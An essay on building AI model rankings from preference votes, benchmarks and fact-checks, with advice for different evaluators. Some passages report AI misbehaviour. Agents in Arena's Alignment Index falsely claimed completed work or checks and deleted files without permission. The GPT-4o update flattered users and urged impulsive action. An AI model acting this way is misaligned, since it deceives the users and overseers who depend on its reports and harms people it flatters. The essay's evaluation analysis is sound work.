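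Both old definitions also undermined the random assignment, because they compared only the sessions in which each model made a mistake, and those sessions are not comparable between models. A strong model may fail only on the hardest commands, where recovery is difficult for anyone. The new definitions are better because they measure all turns or all commands, which removes this problem.

They also make old and new scores hard to compare. Arena reported that many models shifted on Bash Reliability and promised to publish past scores recalculated under both new definitions. Anyone following a model's progress through autumn 2026 needs those recalculated scores, because a jump in October may be due only to the new formula.

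User reactions miss failures that users don't notice, and no change to these two signals can fix that. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, and a user who believes the agent may click "approve". In October Arena launched a separate Alignment Index, which counts false claims of completion, actions without permission and statements wrongly attributed to the user. In the first edition, which compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions, even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed checks they had never performed. Reporting these failures separately makes them easier to see, but it also lets an agent rank high in the main index partly by fooling its users.

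Arena also leaves price out of the index and shows it alongside. In Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, Claude Opus 5.5 had a net improvement of 20.35% at a median cost of $6.17 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol had 13.72% at $0.75. Many buyers would choose the second model, and including price in the composite would have required its designers to guess how much buyers cared about it.

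### Votes and fact-checks in one ranking

Since July 2026, Arena has offered a composite that uses its votes directly, weighting human preference at 75% and factual accuracy at 25%. The composite is off by default, but visitors can turn it on in the text and search leaderboards.

Arena takes a random sample of battles and extracts the claims in each answer that someone could check on the web. AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena adjusts these estimates using claims that have already been verified. It then averages them for each answer. If the averages are $\bar{p}_A$ and $\bar{p}_B$, model A's result in the battle is

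$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\bar{p}_A - \bar{p}_B)/T}}$$

A result of 1 is a complete win for A, and 0.5 is a tie. The constant $T$ controls how much a given gap in accuracy counts. For example, if $T$ were 0.1, averages of 0.9 and 0.8 would give A a result of 0.73.

An answer without checkable claims ties on accuracy with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. If neither answer has checkable claims, only the vote counts. A model could therefore avoid losing on accuracy by never making a checkable claim, but it would presumably lose a lot of votes.

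Arena fits one set of scores to the votes and the fact-checks together, by minimising

$$(1 - w)\,L_{\text{votes}}(s) + w\,L_{\text{facts}}(s)$$

plus a small penalty on extreme scores. Each $L$ is the negative logarithm of a Bradley–Terry likelihood, so a lower value means a better fit, and $w$ is 0.25. For the weight to work as intended, each $L$ has to be an average over its own battles. Arena had checked only about 130,000 text battles, and its millions of votes would otherwise swamp them.

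Suppose model A wins 60% of votes against model B, a lead of 70 points, but averages 40% on the fact-checks. With just these two, the best fit gives A a win rate of 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%, which halves its lead to 35 points. If A averaged 20% on the fact-checks, its lead would disappear.

Accuracy affects the ranking most when models are closely matched. If a model wins 51% of votes against its closest rival, a fact-check result below 47% would put it behind, even though fact-checking has only a quarter of the weight. Accuracy can therefore often decide first place, which supports Arena's expectation that inaccurate models will be essentially unable to top the ranking.

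This method avoids several problems with averaging finished scores. Both components are wins and losses, so there is no need to convert Arena points into percentages, and the margins of error come from the same formula as for votes alone. Arena also chose $T$ to give the fact-check results the same variance as the votes, which brings the effective weights closer to the stated ones, although equal variance across battles doesn't guarantee equal spread across models.

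When Arena raised the weight on accuracy, most of the models voters liked best lost points. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or stayed level, Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell sharply. Preference and accuracy scores had only a weak positive correlation. This is good evidence that fact-checks add something votes miss, provided the AI checkers are accurate. Unlike style control, fact-checks also target errors directly, without treating long or well-formatted answers as suspect.

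The 25% weight on accuracy is still a judgement. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that it is high enough to keep inaccurate models from scoring well but still respects people's preferences. Arena rejected 100% because its checks are pedantic and because an answer that makes no claims is perfectly accurate but useless. Visitors can't change the weight themselves, though Arena has charted how models' scores change with it. A hospital might reasonably want a higher weight than someone looking for help with a short story.

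### The composites side by side

| Composite | Human signal | Form | Weight | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index 5.0.1 | None; model judges compare work in AA-Briefcase | Elo-style rating, rescaled to 0–1 | 15%, including pass-or-fail checks | To cover task success, analysis and presentation together |
| Artificial Analysis indexes for professions | None; same AA-Briefcase rating | Same | 15% to 30% | Weights follow how often each kind of work occurs |
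| Epoch Capabilities Index | Experts' blind comparisons in GDPval, and human grading in some other tests | Scores from 0 to 1 | Set by the statistical fit | Elo-style scores don't fit the 0–1 scale |
| Agent Arena Index | Approval clicks, praise and complaints, responses to corrections | Difference from the average model | 75% | To measure real work, beyond votes alone |
| Arena text and search rankings with factuality on | Pairwise votes | Joint Bradley–Terry fit with fact-checks | 75% | Voters can't easily check facts, but accuracy alone would reward saying nothing |

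## Whether to include preference scores

Arena and Artificial Analysis both say they want to measure how models do on real work, but only Arena includes public votes in a composite. They disagree about what votes measure and what a single ranking is for.

### The case for votes

Many tasks people give AI models have no answer key. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a voting site where people upload a dataset with a question, and two unnamed models each write a full analysis. Over four months, 779 people cast 2,038 votes on reports that averaged 13 pages. In one task about health spending, the winning report included models for individual countries as well as a regression on the pooled data. A benchmark that checked only a final number would have given no credit for the country models.

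Sun and colleagues call human preference "an important complement to automated evaluation". They had three model judges vote on 500 of the same pairs, and each judge agreed with the human vote about two thirds of the time. The judges' rankings of the 12 models had Spearman correlations of 0.46 to 0.64 with the human ranking. Sampling noise lowered these correlations somewhat, since each model appeared only about 83 times in the sample. Even so, the judges clearly weren't a substitute for the voters, although this doesn't show that the voters judged better.

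LMArena adds that around 70% of the prompts on its site are new each month, so a model can't memorise the test. But new prompts protect only against memorised answers. A model that has learned to write long, cheerful answers will write them for new prompts too.

Prolific argues that technical benchmarks fail to capture what people value, such as whether a conversation flows naturally. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. In its survey of 51 people, 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. They most often said that benchmarks miss how well a model fits their workflow and style. But the respondents were volunteers from social media, and 94% were AI experts or other technical people. When asked how they judge answers, 59% chose clarity, but the criterion chosen most often was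 correctness (92%), which benchmarks already try to measure.

The survey also supports testing models on one's own work more than it supports adding public votes to a composite. A model that fits one person's workflow may not fit another's, and pooling everyone's votes hides this difference. Itzhak and colleagues had AI models rewrite coding problems for four invented users, then judge the answers from each user's point of view. For the beginner, one model's win rate in a matchup between GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B was 3% on the original problems, 6% on problems rewritten without personalisation, and 77% on the personalised ones. No real beginners took part, so the size of the change is uncertain, but it suggests that an average user's favourite can be a poor guide to one's own.

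### The case against votes

People vote for answers they like, and sometimes those answers are wrong. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, cites an Arena voter who preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. Surge reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

Surge's 52% disagreement rate is hard to take at face value. If every vote were a choice between two answers, random votes would differ from Surge's judgments only about half the time. The result depends heavily on which votes Surge picked and how it treated ties, and Surge sells human ratings of its own.

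Jung and colleagues provide better evidence from votes on mathematical problems. In the votes they checked, both answers were right 67% of the time, and voters still picked a winner in 56% of those cases. So about 38 of every 100 votes picked a winner between two right answers, while only about 17 chose a right answer over a wrong one. Even in mathematics, most decisive votes therefore depended on something other than the correct result. This can be reasonable, because a right answer with a clear explanation is better than one without.

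Votes are more worrying when presentation and correctness conflict. In 37 of Sun and colleagues' pairs, the model judges agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better figures. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of the 37 (41%), while the judges chose it 68% to 78% of the time. But the same judges determined which report counted as more correct. And with so few pairs, the users' true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 56%.

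Benchmarks also measure correctness imperfectly. Epoch AI had to adjust scores on the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, because 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers were faulty. Researchers can repair faulty problems, though, and FrontierMath now has a second version. A composite also has other components that measure correctness, so voters' mistakes about correctness are a stronger objection to relying on votes alone than to including them.

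Developers can train models to win votes. Mark Zuckerberg said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2025 that it had been "relatively easy" for Meta's team to tune a version of Llama 4 Maverick that could rank near the top of Arena (quoted in Willison, *25 posts tagged "chatbot-arena"*). LMArena considers it "a positive thing" when testing helps optimise models for millions of people's preferences. Developers can also optimise for benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its index may overestimate some models as a result. But Epoch spreads this risk over 59 benchmarks, whereas a composite that gives Arena a large weight depends heavily on one site.

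The ranking also depends on who votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) fitted separate Bradley–Terry rankings to different groups of Arena votes. Rankings differed much more between languages than between random groups of votes or between tasks, and votes within a language agreed far more than votes overall. Even the highest-ranked models varied substantially between language families.

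A single score can hide such a division. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, A to F. Sixty percent of users rank them in alphabetical order, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The alphabetically earlier model wins every matchup 60–40, so the Bradley–Terry model also ranks them in alphabetical order. A user in the minority who tries the top three will therefore find only their three least favourite models.

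Haghtalab and colleagues suggest a rule to prevent this. For any $k$ and any model outside the top $k$, at most $1/k$ of users should prefer that model to every model in the top $k$. Here, 40% of users, more than a third, prefer F to all of the top three, so the ranking breaks the rule. Putting F in third place fixes it. Their method for building such rankings needs more votes from each user as $k$ grows. Most Arena voters cast only a few, so the site would probably have to collect votes differently.

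Benchmarks also reflect their designers' view of what matters, because the designers choose the tasks. But the tasks in a fixed benchmark stay the same, while an influx of new visitors can change a vote-based ranking even if no model has changed.

Finally, votes can make a composite harder to interpret. The Italian Institute of Statistics (2024) lists ease of interpretation as an advantage of composites over separate indicators, but warns that a poorly built composite can mislead. An average of pass rates has a fairly plain meaning, since a model that scores 60 completes about 60% of the tasks. Adding a rescaled Arena score removes that meaning. This objection applies less to Epoch's index, because its scores are already abstract.

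### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were using. Its responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI explained the failure in two reports. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal in training, which made the model more likely to write the kinds of answers people had approved of. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

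Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery as such. No test in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

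Approval from many users misled OpenAI, and more of it wouldn't have helped. The company's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other measures, and the same kind of click had helped train the model, so the test was partly checking whether the training had worked. In its first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Compliments that are pleasant in a single answer can be harmful over weeks of conversations about someone's job or marriage.

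The testers' impressions were right. The testers knew OpenAI's written principles for its models and had spent significant time with each new one, so their impressions were very different from a vote after one exchange. But this is a single case, and people know about it because the testers turned out to be right. OpenAI's reports don't include how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out fine, so nobody outside the company can tell how reliable such warnings are.

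The episode doesn't clearly support either side of the argument about composites. The fixed tests and the user feedback both looked good, so a composite of the two would probably have favoured the update whatever their weights. OpenAI lacked a measurement of flattery, which it then added to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release if qualitative evidence indicates behaviour problems, even if A/B tests look good.

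### Other ways to use votes

An evaluator has options between giving preference scores a large weight and leaving them out. Models P, Q and R from the weighting example illustrate these options. On the benchmark, P scores 62, Q 58 and R 55. On Arena, Q scores 1,500, R 1,490 and P 1,460.

Giving preference scores a small weight limits the damage from biased or dishonest votes. With a weight of 10% and a fixed 1,000-point range, Q gains 0.4 composite points from its lead on Arena, while P gains 3.6 from its lead on the benchmark. But the 34 Arena points separating the top 15 text models in November 2026 would amount to only about a third of a composite point. The publisher would still need an Arena score for every model and would have to explain the conversion, even though the component would rarely change the result.

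Showing the scores in separate columns avoids the conversion. Readers can still rule out R, which scores lower than Q in both columns, but they have to choose between P and Q themselves. A publisher can also give each column its own warning. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's voting site, describes the site's leaderboard as "exploratory and educational, not a formal benchmark", because the results depend on who votes and what they ask.

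An evaluator could set a **minimum standard** by dropping every model below 1,480 on Arena, which removes P, and ranking the rest on the benchmark. This suits a product that people have to enjoy using, but the cut-off is arbitrary, and P may have missed it by chance. A minimum standard also excludes only models that people dislike. The GPT-4o update would have passed easily, so a good vote score alone should never be enough to approve a model.

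Votes could serve as a tie-breaker, deciding the order only when benchmark scores are too close to separate the models. If differences under 6 points count as ties, Q ranks above P on votes. However, this rule can produce a circular ranking. If R had an Arena score of 1,510, R would beat Q on votes, Q would beat P on votes, and P would beat R on the benchmark. Sorting the models into fixed bands by benchmark score and using votes only within each band prevents this.

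Preference votes should get most or all of the weight where taste is the criterion, as with a pleasant voice, an attractive picture or a funny poem, because how much people like the result is close to what the evaluation is meant to measure. Votes should get no weight on a mathematics problem. Many tasks involve both taste and correctness. A data report, for example, needs good charts and correct statistics, so the evaluator has to check the statistics separately.

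Letting readers set the weights makes sense for those who know what they need, and Jung and colleagues' interface also lets them choose the kinds of prompt. But many readers will probably never change the settings, so the publisher still has to choose a sensible default. A company can also pick whichever weights put its own model first and advertise the result.

### A company choosing a support chatbot

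A support chatbot has to give correct information about one company's products, which no public ranking tests. The company should use public scores, including those based on votes, only to pick three or four candidate models. It should then test those models on several hundred of its own past customer questions.

Staff should first mark each answer right or wrong according to company policy. Customers or staff can then vote on pairs of answers that both passed, without seeing the models' names. This order stops a friendly tone from making up for a wrong answer. If one model gets 4% of answers wrong and another 1%, the first gives 300 more wrong answers in every 10,000, and few companies should accept that for a 55% win rate on tone. About 400 decisive votes are enough to measure the win rate to within 5 percentage points.

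A new company with no past customer questions has to rely more on public votes, and should use votes in its customers' language and on similar requests. Jung and colleagues give an invented example of a tutoring company that leaves out programming prompts and gives extra weight to explanations suited to their audience. After launch, any company should also track whether customers come back with the same problem, because a chatbot could earn high satisfaction scores by telling people what they want to hear.

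### A researcher tracking capability over years

This researcher should leave votes out of the main measure. Arena has changed its filters, weighting and treatment of style, and each change can move scores even when the models stay the same. Votes on ordinary questions also become a weaker measure of capability as models improve, because when both answers are right, voters can only choose for other reasons.

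Preference scores do have the advantage of having no maximum, while models eventually get nearly everything right on a benchmark. An index like Epoch's deals with this limit by adding harder benchmarks and estimating their difficulty. Its scores can also be compared with an outside measure. When the index launched, a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to doubling the length of the tasks that models could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. A 50-point gain on Arena means only that voters would choose the new model over the old one 57% of the time.

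Epoch refits the whole index as results come in, and old scores can shift slightly, so the researcher should save dated copies. Refitting the index without GDPval and the creative writing test would help show whether the trend depends on human or model judgement. To study how people's preferences have changed, the researcher should put votes in a separate series, recompute all the scores with one method, and use matchups against a few unchanged reference models.

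### A publisher of a general ranking

Readers of a general ranking want different things, so the publisher should print a composite that excludes public votes, with a preference score beside it. The publisher should label that score "preference", not "quality", and show its margin of error. If many readers want models for work with checkable results, sorting by the composite is the better default. If most want a chatbot for everyday conversation, sorting by votes is reasonable, as long as the publisher also checks facts, as Arena does in its optional composite.

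Publishers who insist on a single combined score can include votes if they state how many Arena points offset one benchmark point, leave out scores that Arena still marks as preliminary, and show how each model's rank changes when votes get no weight. For image and speech models, where taste matters more, votes can reasonably decide most of the ranking. Publishers should also offer rankings by language where there are enough votes, since English and Russian speakers, for example, may prefer different models.
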